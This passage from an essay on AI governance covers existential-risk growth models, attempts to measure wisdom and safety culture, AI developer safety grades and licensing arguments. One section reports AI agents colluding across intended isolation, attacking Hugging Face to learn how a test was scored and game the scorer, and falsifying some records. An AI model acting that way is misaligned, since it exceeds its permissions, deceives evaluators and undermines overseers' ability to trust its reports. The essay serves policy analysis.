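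The yearly risk then rises, peaks and falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Their simulation sets today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. In the simulation, the risk starts falling in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving human-made risks indefinitely is about 65 per cent. Leaping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. With their numbers, the risk eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year, but this is enough to keep the total risk finite.

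These results apply when all the technologies that affect risk speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology advances. The level of technology at time t is (1 + t)^k, and safety measures divide the risk by (1 + t)^2. The chance of survival is about 14 per cent if k is 0.5, but zero if faster progress raises k to 1.5.

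People who worry about AI think its power is growing faster than our ability to govern it. Amodei contrasts the progress of AI models, which could hardly program at all in 2022, with the pace of Congress, which can take several years to act. AI may speed up safety research and help officials do their work. But legislators still have to negotiate and courts have to hear cases, so parts of governance probably won't get much faster.

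Developing a technology can also be risky in itself, as when a company trains a model with unknown abilities. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If nobody responds with better safety measures, faster progress raises total risk when ζ is above 1, meaning that doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly risk. If governments are already responding in the best way, a brief acceleration still lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in their simulation. The limit is this high partly because they assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, which is true of testing wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment that every laboratory must buy.

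In their 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this to mean that people outrun risk instead of eliminating it by waiting. That reading goes too far, because a passage the commentary quotes from the paper accepts that the safest growth rate can be finite, so growth can also be too fast. The 2024 version explicitly leaves room for strict rules on dangerous technologies, and growth helps in its model partly because richer societies regulate more strictly.

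*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is less encouraging about AI in particular. In its models, faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction if nobody works to reduce the danger from transformative AI. People whose enjoyment of extra wealth falls quickly as they get richer would then accept very little risk, however fast AI made the economy grow. The same preference makes growth safe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model because it encourages rich societies to spend heavily on safety, but it is also a reason not to gamble on becoming much richer.

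The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether governments respond well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume they do, but admit that bad enough policy could reverse the result. A good response might include a licensing system or a speed limit on AI, so their model does not settle whether developers should need permission.

### Whether people will become wise enough

People who would wait for wisdom assume that it will eventually arrive. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wisdom will reduce risk far or fast enough. He challenges the "time of perils" hypothesis that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. According to *Summary*, Harris's short account of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, the hypothesis needs the dangerous period to last less than 50 centuries and the risk afterwards to be below 1 per cent per century. A risk of 0.1 per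 cent a year is about 9.5 per cent per century, so it would have to fall roughly tenfold and then stay low.

Thorstad considers two ways in which humanity might become wiser. One is better cooperation, so that governments act for everyone and not just for their own citizens. But some countries contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people. If their governments care about their own citizens, they already have about a seventh of the reason to prevent extinction that a world government would have. Uniting the world would make that motive at most about seven times stronger, and a stronger motive does not guarantee that anyone knows how to prevent extinction.

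Governments might also become more patient and give more weight to future generations. Thorstad thinks voters would probably resist a government much more patient than they are. These are good objections to the hope that wisdom alone will make us safe, though they don't prove it can't. Better cooperation could end an arms race, which might reduce risk by much more than we would expect from the change in each country's motives.

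Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils, but he criticises an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model for treating consumption instead of technology as the source of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem because technology raises risk directly in it, but Thorstad's other objection, that real governments may fall far short of the best policy, still applies.

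His argument is a problem for anyone who would hold AI back until humanity is wise, because that might never happen. It is less of a problem for people who would wait for something more specific, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers. Researchers could find such a method without making humanity more patient or united. But the method would protect people only from the danger it was designed for, and a later technology might create a different one.

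### Why governance often arrives late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a further difficulty in 1980. People can change a technology easily when it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. Later, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then companies have invested, workers depend on the industry and customers have arranged their lives around the product.

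The Collingridge dilemma is a serious problem for the view that governance must come first, since nobody can write good rules for harms they cannot foresee. It is also a problem for the hope that governance will catch up, because by the time people understand the harms, the industry will be harder to change. Amodei cites the dilemma when explaining why Anthropic supported only disclosure rules at first.

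According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised people to keep several technical options open, prefer designs that tolerate errors and avoid depending on a few large, specialised installations. For AI, this might mean that a hospital should keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system. Such spare capacity costs money and looks wasteful until someone needs it.

Past experience is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory may use an original process, but chemists already know what many of its pollutants will do. Even then, control usually comes late. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they made manufacturers cut emissions. The article calls this a success only if nature is resilient enough to recover.

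AI creates both familiar and unfamiliar risks. Governments already know how dangerous pathogens spread and what a cyberattack can do to a hospital, so they can prepare for AI that helps someone cause an outbreak or carry out an attack. They have no experience of losing control of a system more capable than people. The article finds that broad, poorly defined capabilities are among the hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description.

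Sometimes people can learn to govern a technology only by using it. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, an essay in favour of faster progress, quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that people who must know the outcome before they act can never act. Amodei's view that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023 is a version of the same argument. But researchers do not always need to sell a technology to millions of people to learn from it. They can study a model in a secure laboratory, and can often learn about a dangerous ability from a weaker model that has only part of it.

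A workable rule is that governance can follow the technology and improve through mistakes as long as people can repair the harm. Safeguards against irreparable harm have to exist beforehand, so for such harm even the most lenient version of the premise requires the same thing as the strictest. Someone still has to judge which kind of harm a model might do, and this is hardest when the model is new.

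### Aircraft, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons

Three earlier technologies show how long governance can take and how much the delay matters.

| Technology | First success | Major controls | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | December 1903 | US federal law on licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, May 1926 | 22 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | Voluntary moratorium, July 1974; US research guidelines, June 1976 | 2 to 4 years |
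| Nuclear weapons | July 1945 | Treaty banning most nuclear tests, August 1963; Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | 18 to 25 years |

A long lag in governing aviation was tolerable because even a terrible crash left everyone else able to learn from it. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators found that repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the metal, and engineers designed later aircraft accordingly. A rule requiring governance to come first would have kept the Comet on the ground, but it might also have delayed this discovery.

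Aviation was also relatively easy to govern once governments tried. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the safety of aviation and nuclear power partly to backup systems and to skilled organisations that run standardised equipment or a small number of sites. Frontier AI resembles these industries in that only a few companies can train the largest models, but a finished model, unlike a power station, can be copied by a thief.

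Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is the best case for acting early. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made the first recombinant DNA molecules in 1972. Two years later, Berg and other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop the most worrying experiments. They discussed safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria, so early caution did not prevent an important medical benefit.

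The scientists at Asilomar had advantages that AI developers lack. Relatively few laboratories did the work, public money paid for much of it, and no company yet had a product to protect. The experiments also turned out to be much less dangerous than some people had feared. Asilomar therefore shows that researchers can pause and write rules early, but it doesn't show that those rules would have contained a dangerous organism.

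Governance of nuclear weapons lagged behind their power when the stakes were highest. A law signed in August 1946 put the American programme under civilian control, but American and Soviet leaders agreed to ban most tests only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to war. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that the delay was safe. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 44 per cent. Governance capacity can also shrink. New START, a treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, reached its expiry date in February 2026.

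### Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face

In 2026 governments had to respond to AI much faster than they once did to aircraft. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public over safety concerns. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, Mythos was the first of a new class of models that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed and precision. By the date of that report, 5 May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its capabilities and Chinese laboratories were trying to catch up, so one company's restraint could give defenders only a limited head start.

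The American government made its own task harder in January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked an order that had asked developers to evaluate their models' safety and report on those with potential military uses. Fifteen months later, the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models before release, and the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, Amodei worried that such early steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

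The response was quick by historical standards, but officials were improvising after the capability already existed. The delay was survivable partly because people can often fix software once they know about a flaw. Amodei thinks serious biological risks may come next. There is no comparable fix for a pandemic, so a similar delay could do far more harm.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July tested whether a leading developer could govern its own systems. OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and both published reports on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*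 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of bounds, but they took part because they expected it to help the group.

OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the attack and longer to understand it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* shows that people first thought the agents had broken in to steal the answers to a test. More than a month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick the scoring program. A company that believed the first explanation might have hidden its answers better without addressing the larger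 problem.

In about 7 per cent of the records they checked, Wijk and colleagues also found small parts that agents had falsified. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But human investigators rely on the same records, and a more capable system might falsify them more thoroughly.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand complete records and six days at its offices. It did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They said it had removed nothing important beyond what they disclosed. This was unusually open for a company that had just had an embarrassing failure, but the public's understanding of the incident still depended on OpenAI's willingness to let outsiders in. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. METR had already documented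 dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The investigator is less confident than Kapoor and Narayanan that society will get enough warning. Nobody can yet tell who is right, but if the investigator is right, developers and governments cannot wait for a clearer warning before they build the means to notice and stop the next attack.

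## What adequate wisdom or stewardship would mean, and whether it can be measured

People who say that nobody is yet wise enough to build very powerful AI could mean the person in charge, the company, or the society that has to live with the result. A cautious chief executive may run a company whose engineers are too afraid of missing a deadline to report a problem. Or a company may have a good safety committee that its leaders can overrule, as OpenAI does, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers.

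A careful society can also have a careless company. The EU leads in AI safety regulation, yet Mistral, Europe's top developer, ranks last of nine in the index. A company can look better than it is because of where it operates. According to the index, the score of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is largely due to Chinese regulation and owes little to the company's own leadership.

Stewardship means handling a dangerous technology with competence, restraint and accountability. A person, a company or a society can do this, so anyone who designs a fitness test has to decide whose fitness to assess. Wisdom is an older and vaguer idea, and most research on it concerns individuals.

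### What philosophers mean by wisdom

In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi declares that nobody is wiser than Socrates. Socrates questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they all claim to know more than they do. One reading is that people are wise to the extent that they believe they are unwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) rejects this theory because many people who think they are unwise are right. An AI executive who keeps warning the public about AI shows some humility, but may have no idea how to control it.

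The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Wisdom* considers whether being wise means thinking you know something only when you have very good grounds for it. Someone who knows a few trivial facts and claims nothing more would meet that standard, so it can't be all there is to wisdom. But it is the part an outsider could most easily check in an AI developer. *Certified Safe* proposes making companies forecast what their models will be able to do, and an examiner could record how often the forecasts were right.

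Many philosophers think a wise person must know how to live well. Aristotle observed that some brilliant thinkers knew remarkable things but not what was good for them. Robert Nozick thought wise people understand, among other things, which dangers threaten their goals, what they cannot achieve, and when they have achieved enough. Some philosophers add that wise people must act on what they know, since a reckless person may know what to do and still not do it. A developer fails in this way if it publishes an excellent account of the risks and then ignores it.

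Jason Swartwood compares wisdom to the expertise of a firefighter, which suggests that people can train and test it. Matt Stichter discusses the difficulty that people need feedback to develop a skill, but it is hard to find out whether a moral decision was right. Firefighters soon see whether the fire goes out. But a laboratory that takes a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of disaster will probably avoid it, and its leaders may then conclude that their judgment was sound.

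Philosophers also disagree about whether wise people have to be good. Aristotle thought they did, but Dennis Whitcomb argues that a deeply evil person could be wise. If Whitcomb is right, a regulator that tested only for wisdom might approve someone with terrible aims. Swartwood adds that wisdom is an ideal, so we cannot determine what should count as wise from research into how people behave alone. Somebody has to make a moral choice about the criteria before anyone can measure wisdom.

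### Testing people for wisdom

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom anyway, in two main ways. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, an interviewer describes a stranger's problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry at once, and asks the participant to think aloud about it. Trained raters then score the answer on five criteria:

- knowledge of human life
- knowledge of ways to deal with its problems
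- awareness of how people's circumstances differ
- tolerance of other people's values
- the ability to handle uncertainty

The cheaper way to measure wisdom is a questionnaire on which people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem."

Self-report is an odd way to look for wisdom, because a wise person is unlikely to claim to be wise. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) compared the Berlin test with three self-report questionnaires, using 47 people whom others had nominated as wise and 123 members of the public. The questionnaires correlated with one another at 0.26 to 0.58 and with the Berlin test at 0.23 to 0.30, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the Berlin test shared at most 9 per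 cent with any questionnaire. Someone who scored very high on one test could easily look ordinary on another.

The nominees scored higher on all four measures, but on the Berlin test the difference was only marginally significant once Glück and colleagues controlled for education and vocabulary. A regulator who used the test might partly be rewarding articulate people.

*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined the results of dozens of studies. The table shows how strongly other traits correlate with self-reported wisdom and with wisdom that raters judge from people's answers.

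| Trait | Self-reported wisdom | Wisdom as raters judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Intelligence | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Age was barely correlated with wisdom (0.04 across all the measures). People who rate themselves as wise tend to be happy and open-minded, but that is of little use to a licensing board. The board would want to know whether they make better decisions when they hold power, which Dong and colleagues did not examine.

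In 2019, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and other wisdom researchers tried to agree on a definition of wisdom, which they published in 2020 as the "common wisdom model". *Wisdom in the digital age* explains that the model has two parts. One is moral aspiration, such as wanting to balance one's own interests with other people's. The other is "perspectival meta-cognition", which means considering several points of view, weighing them in context and knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

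In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, Judith Glück (2020) accepts that these qualities are central, but thinks the model describes wise reasoning better than wise behaviour. She writes that she could probably produce an answer that raters would score as wise, yet she still sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. She complains that the model leaves out empathy and emotional control, which 30 experts in an earlier survey rated on average 8.3 and 8.0 out of 9 for importance to wisdom. She also points out that no researcher has put people into real difficulties to see how wisely they act.

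*Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* reports five studies in which people who reasoned more wisely had less polarised attitudes towards opposing groups. Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, argue that wise reasoning also helps leaders and encourages cooperation. But the five studies were correlational, and being fair-minded towards opponents is very different from giving up a profitable product.

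The most useful result for AI may come from an experiment by Grossmann and Ethan Kross that Glück describes. People reasoned less wisely when they imagined their own partner cheating on them than when they imagined it happening to someone else. If the same is true in business, even a wise chief executive is badly placed to judge whether the company's own model is too dangerous. This is a reason to give that decision to an outsider, even if we can't tell which executives are wise.

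### Safety culture at nuclear plants

Organisations are easier to assess than people in one respect, because an examiner can question many employees and compare their answers with the organisation's record. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the nuclear industry began to talk about "safety culture", meaning the shared beliefs and habits that determine, for example, whether workers report mistakes. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) found that the lack of a strong safety culture was an important contributing factor in the 2011 disaster.

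*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) tested whether a survey could detect such differences. The researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each American nuclear site to take part, and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 of the sites (97 per cent). The questions covered, for example, whether safety came before production and whether people felt able to admit mistakes. They then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in the same year and the next.

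Sites with better scores generally performed better. Six of the eleven correlations were statistically significant in the first year and seven in the second, whereas chance alone would have produced about one among all 22. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so the survey accounted for between 7 and 21 per cent of the differences between sites. The correlation with unplanned reactor shutdowns was −0.37 in the first year and −0.27 in the second. Assuming that scores and shutdowns both followed a bell curve, the better-scoring of two randomly chosen sites would have had fewer shutdowns about 62 per cent of the time in the first year and 59 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

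The survey would help an inspector decide where to look first, but it is far too weak a basis for deciding who may run a reactor. Only three of the performance measures were significantly related to survey scores in both years, and the workplace accident rate was not significantly related to them in either year. Morrow and colleagues warn that their results cannot show whether a good culture causes good performance, and that nobody has established what score would count as healthy.

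The study also could not compare fit operators with unfit ones, because every site in it already had a licence and regular inspections. None of the sites had a catastrophe in those two years. The survey predicted minor failures, and using it to judge the risk of major ones requires assuming that the two are related.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been similarly cautious about how it uses safety culture. After inspectors discovered serious damage to the reactor vessel lid at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant in 2002, the agency strengthened its ability to detect weak safety cultures during inspections, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. But it does not require plants to have a good safety culture. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) complains on the Union of Concerned Scientists website that the agency's 2011 policy statement only tells plant owners how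 valuable a good culture would be. The NRC's restraint is easier to defend than Lochbaum allows, because nobody can define a passing score for safety culture.

### Lawyers and bankers

American states ask would-be lawyers about their past, including debts, arrests and trouble at university, to judge whether they have the character to practise. In *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman compared the application files of about 1,300 lawyers who had joined the Connecticut bar around 1990 with the lawyers' later disciplinary records. Some facts in the files were associated with a higher risk of discipline, but they were very poor predictors of which individual lawyers would be disciplined.

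Predicting which applicants will commit serious misconduct is hard mainly because such misconduct is rare. Suppose that 2 in 100 lawyers eventually face discipline, and that applicants with a bad debt face three times that risk, or 6 in 100. A board that rejected every applicant with a bad debt would be wrong about 94 of every 100 it refused. An AI regulator would have even less evidence, because there are only a few frontier developers to study.

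Bank regulators apply a "fit and proper" test to the people who run banks. In Britain, they assess a person's honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. The British regulator still approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, who became chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013. When a parliamentary committee asked Flowers that year how large the bank's assets were, he said £3 billion, but the true figure was about £47 billion.

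The competence test failed badly in this case, though it should have been the easy part. Since 2016 Britain has also required banks to name the senior manager responsible for each important area, so that the regulator can hold that person to account if something goes wrong, which relies less on predicting character. An AI regulator could likewise require a named person to sign off each decision to train or release a model, without claiming to know whether that person is wise.

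### How AI developers score

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed regular attempt to grade AI developers. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from published documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table, taken from the institute's scorecard, shows the overall results and those for the four areas closest to stewardship.

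| Developer | Overall (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C− | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | D | F |
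| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for keeping control of very advanced AI. This area matters most to people who want to hold developers back, and every company got its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, in it. The companies got their best grades for sharing information, which is the easiest area for outsiders to observe.

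The large gaps in the table probably reflect real differences, since DeepSeek and Mistral have published no full safety framework. The small gaps are much weaker evidence of a difference. OpenAI, for example, fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but missed the higher grade by only 0.02 points. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the experts disagreed.

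The institute is also an advocate. It ran the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* reports that it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and the panel included respected academics, but a government could not reasonably use the grades to decide who gets a licence.

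The grades also don't measure how safe any product is, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and judged OpenAI the best of the nine at assessing risk because the company ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack suggests that a company can test its models more thoroughly than its rivals do and still not know what the models are doing, though one incident cannot discredit a grade that was only a C+.

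Other raters can rank companies differently. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of those may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, a weakness of any rating based on public documents.

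### Whether developers keep their promises

A record of keeping promises is better evidence of restraint than a well-written policy, because keeping a promise can cost money. The record is poor. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. It recommends that Anthropic reverse the change it made in the third version of its safety policy. Several of these companies also banned military uses of their models and later sought defence work.

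Some companies that promised to pause now say that whether they do will depend on their competitors, though they knew they had competitors when they made the promise. Their argument is reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a company that makes its caution depend on its rivals is promising to be only about as careful as the least careful of them.

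Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. Anthropic's delay to a training run in November, after the index had closed, is evidence to the contrary. The company gave something up by delaying, but the delay was short and Anthropic chose the terms itself.

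A regulator could greatly improve this kind of evidence by requiring each developer to register its safety commitments, with a date and a condition that outsiders can check, and to report every change with reasons. After a few years there would be a record of which companies kept their commitments when doing so was against their interests. Someone would still have to judge the reasons for each change, because breaking a commitment can be justified if circumstances change or the commitment was foolish.

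### What would make a society ready

Holding every developer back until someone is "wise enough" sets a condition that no one can work towards. A more useful standard would list specific abilities and a way to test each one.

| Ability | A practical test |
|---|---|
| Detection | Can officials discover a serious incident when the developer has missed it or kept quiet? |
| Expertise | Can government staff evaluate a new model without relying on the company's explanation? |
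| Legal power | Is there an official who can lawfully order a halt today, and a court that can review the order quickly? |
| Ability to stop | In an unannounced drill, how long does it take to shut down every copy of a model? |
| Ability to recover | Can hospitals, banks and power companies keep working if an attack disables their computers for a week? |

The United States would do badly on several of these. Outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face attack thoroughly only because OpenAI gave them access, and New York's AI office had no full-time staff before September 2026. People could not stop a model whose weights are already public, so a drill would have nothing to test.

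An average score across the list would be misleading, since a failure at one step can make success at the others useless. For example, a country's excellent experts cannot make up for a lack of legal power to stop anything. Small failure rates also compound. If officials have a 90 per cent chance of success at each of four steps (detecting a danger, understanding it, having the power to act and stopping it), and failures are independent, all four steps succeed only 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, of the time.

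The Global Health Security Index is an attempt to measure readiness for another kind of catastrophe. In October 2019 it rated 195 countries on their preparation for epidemics and put the United States first and Britain second. Both then had very high death tolls from COVID-19. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores still tended to have fewer excess deaths, after allowing for age and under-reporting. But the index was badly wrong about the countries at the top, partly because having laboratories and plans doesn't guarantee that leaders will use them well.

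Drills are more informative than checklists, but they cannot reproduce the political pressure of a real emergency. An official who orders a halt in an exercise does not have to face investors, voters or a rival country that is still building advanced AI.

### When a measure becomes a target

When little depends on a score, a good score and good practice tend to go together because the practice produces the score. Once the score decides who gets a licence, companies look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with safety. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and it occurs when a measure stops working because people aim at it.

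A simple model shows how much presentation can weaken a score as a measure of quality. Let a company's score be *q* + *g*, where *q* is its real quality and *g* is the part it gets from presentation, and suppose that the two are independent. If the variance of *g* across companies is a quarter that of *q*, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If a licence leads some companies to put great effort into presentation, and the variance of *g* rises to four times that of *q*, the correlation falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, even though no company has become less safe.

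AI developers already have opportunities to improve their safety scores without improving their conduct. The Future of Life Institute's index gives each company a list of ways to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. That may be good advice, but publishing a policy doesn't ensure good conduct. Meta scored reasonably well for the quality of its whistleblowing policy while, according to the index, enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Five developers also published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the index found that these sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

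Staff surveys are just as vulnerable. In the nuclear study, workers rated their own personal responsibility at an average of 6.5 out of 7, and this was the least useful part of the survey. Almost everyone knows the expected answer to a question about their own attitude to safety. If workers' jobs depended on their employer's licence, they would have a reason to give the expected answers to the other questions too.

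Regulators can make cheating harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them often, visiting without warning and interviewing staff where managers can't hear. They can also prefer evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a release that the company cancelled. But secrecy makes it harder for a company to prepare to meet the standard or to challenge an unfair refusal.

### What an examiner could check

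The evidence is much better for some parts of stewardship than for others.

| Part of stewardship | What an examiner can check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Resistance to staged break-ins; accuracy of past forecasts; time taken to notice a planted fault | Whether the company could handle a danger nobody has seen before |
| Accountability | Who signs off each decision; whether outsiders have access; whether the company reports incidents on time | Whether people inside feel free to speak |
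| Restraint | Written conditions for stopping; who has the power to stop; past delays and broken promises | Whether the company would stop when the stakes are highest |

An examiner can plant a fault in a laboratory's systems and time how long the staff take to find it, which a questionnaire could not reveal. A company's willingness to stop is much harder to test, because the case that matters has not happened yet and will probably involve more money and pressure than any before it. Past restraint is the best available evidence, but a new company has no record, and an older one may have changed leaders since then.

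Checks like these are better at identifying companies that are clearly unfit than at proving that any company is fit. Most people, however they define wisdom, would agree that a developer has failed if it cannot keep intruders out, hides incidents or has nobody with the power to halt a training run. Passing every check shows only that a developer lacks the faults the examiner knew to look for. A regulator could therefore refuse the worst applicants on fairly firm evidence, but approving even the best would require trusting their judgment in a situation that nobody has faced.

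## Can a licence be justified without an agreed measure of wisdom?

An examiner can identify the worst AI developers but cannot certify the best, so a government that wants to license developers has to decide whether identifying the worst is enough. Philosophers have debated much the same difficulty when asking whether parents should need a licence and whether people who know nothing about politics should be allowed to vote. The debate about parents concerns dangerous activities and the debate about voters concerns power over other people, and training a frontier model may involve both.

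### LaFollette's three conditions

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, argued that the state should require every parent to have a licence. He began by asking why we already license drivers, doctors and lawyers, and found three conditions:

1. The activity could harm other people.
2. Doing it safely requires competence.
3. We have a moderately reliable way to find out who is competent.

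He says that regulating an activity is desirable in theory if it is dangerous and takes competence, but that the state should demand a licence only if it also has a reliable test of that competence.

Training frontier models easily meets LaFollette's harm condition, which requires only that the activity be potentially harmful. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026 while still being tested, and most opponents of licensing accept that AI can do damage.

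The competence condition is slightly harder to meet. A developer that cannot guard its weights or notice what its agents are doing is clearly more dangerous than one that can. But LaFollette assumes that some people are competent. A driving test can identify good drivers because they exist. If nobody knows how to control a system, requiring a licence to develop it would amount to a prohibition. A fitness test therefore makes sense only for models that at least one developer could control.

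Most of the dispute is about the test. LaFollette accepts an imperfect one. We license drivers even though some good drivers freeze during the exam, some bad ones get lucky, and the exam doesn't measure a sense of responsibility at all. But he thinks that if a test is faulty enough, the state should stop licensing until it has a better one.

He also explains how researchers might build a better one. They would give every prospective parent a set of tests, follow the families for years, and see which scores correlated with abuse or neglect. Nobody could do this for AI developers, because there are too few of them and researchers must never allow the outcome that matters most to happen.

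LaFollette's best evidence that we already accept imperfect tests is adoption. Officials investigate people who want to adopt, and surely turn away some who would have been good parents. We tolerate this because we would rather disappoint them than let just anyone adopt. He adds that, on the figures he had, adoptive parents were about five times less likely than biological parents to abuse their children. His moral point doesn't depend on this statistic, which doesn't show that the screening works. People who go to the trouble of adopting may be unusually committed to begin with, and LaFollette himself thinks they are less likely to mistreat a child.

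LaFollette says in a footnote that how reliable a "moderately reliable" test must be depends on the stakes. The test must be extremely accurate if an activity can do only a little harm and a licence would be a heavy burden, but it can be much cruder if the harm could be enormous and the burden is small. A ban on training frontier models would cost a company a great deal of money, but the possible harm from training them is vastly greater, so under this rule even a poor fitness test could justify requiring a licence.

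### His revision and his critics

Thirty years later, in *Licensing parents revisited*, LaFollette (2010) developed the comparison with professionals more fully, arguing that a parent's relationship with a child resembles a professional's relationship with the people she serves. He also required that the benefits of a licensing scheme outweigh any theoretical reasons against it. LaFollette considers the later paper an improvement, but for AI the original comparison with parents fits better in one way. Most people whom a dangerous model could harm did not choose its developer, just as children do not choose their parents, whereas patients usually choose their doctor.

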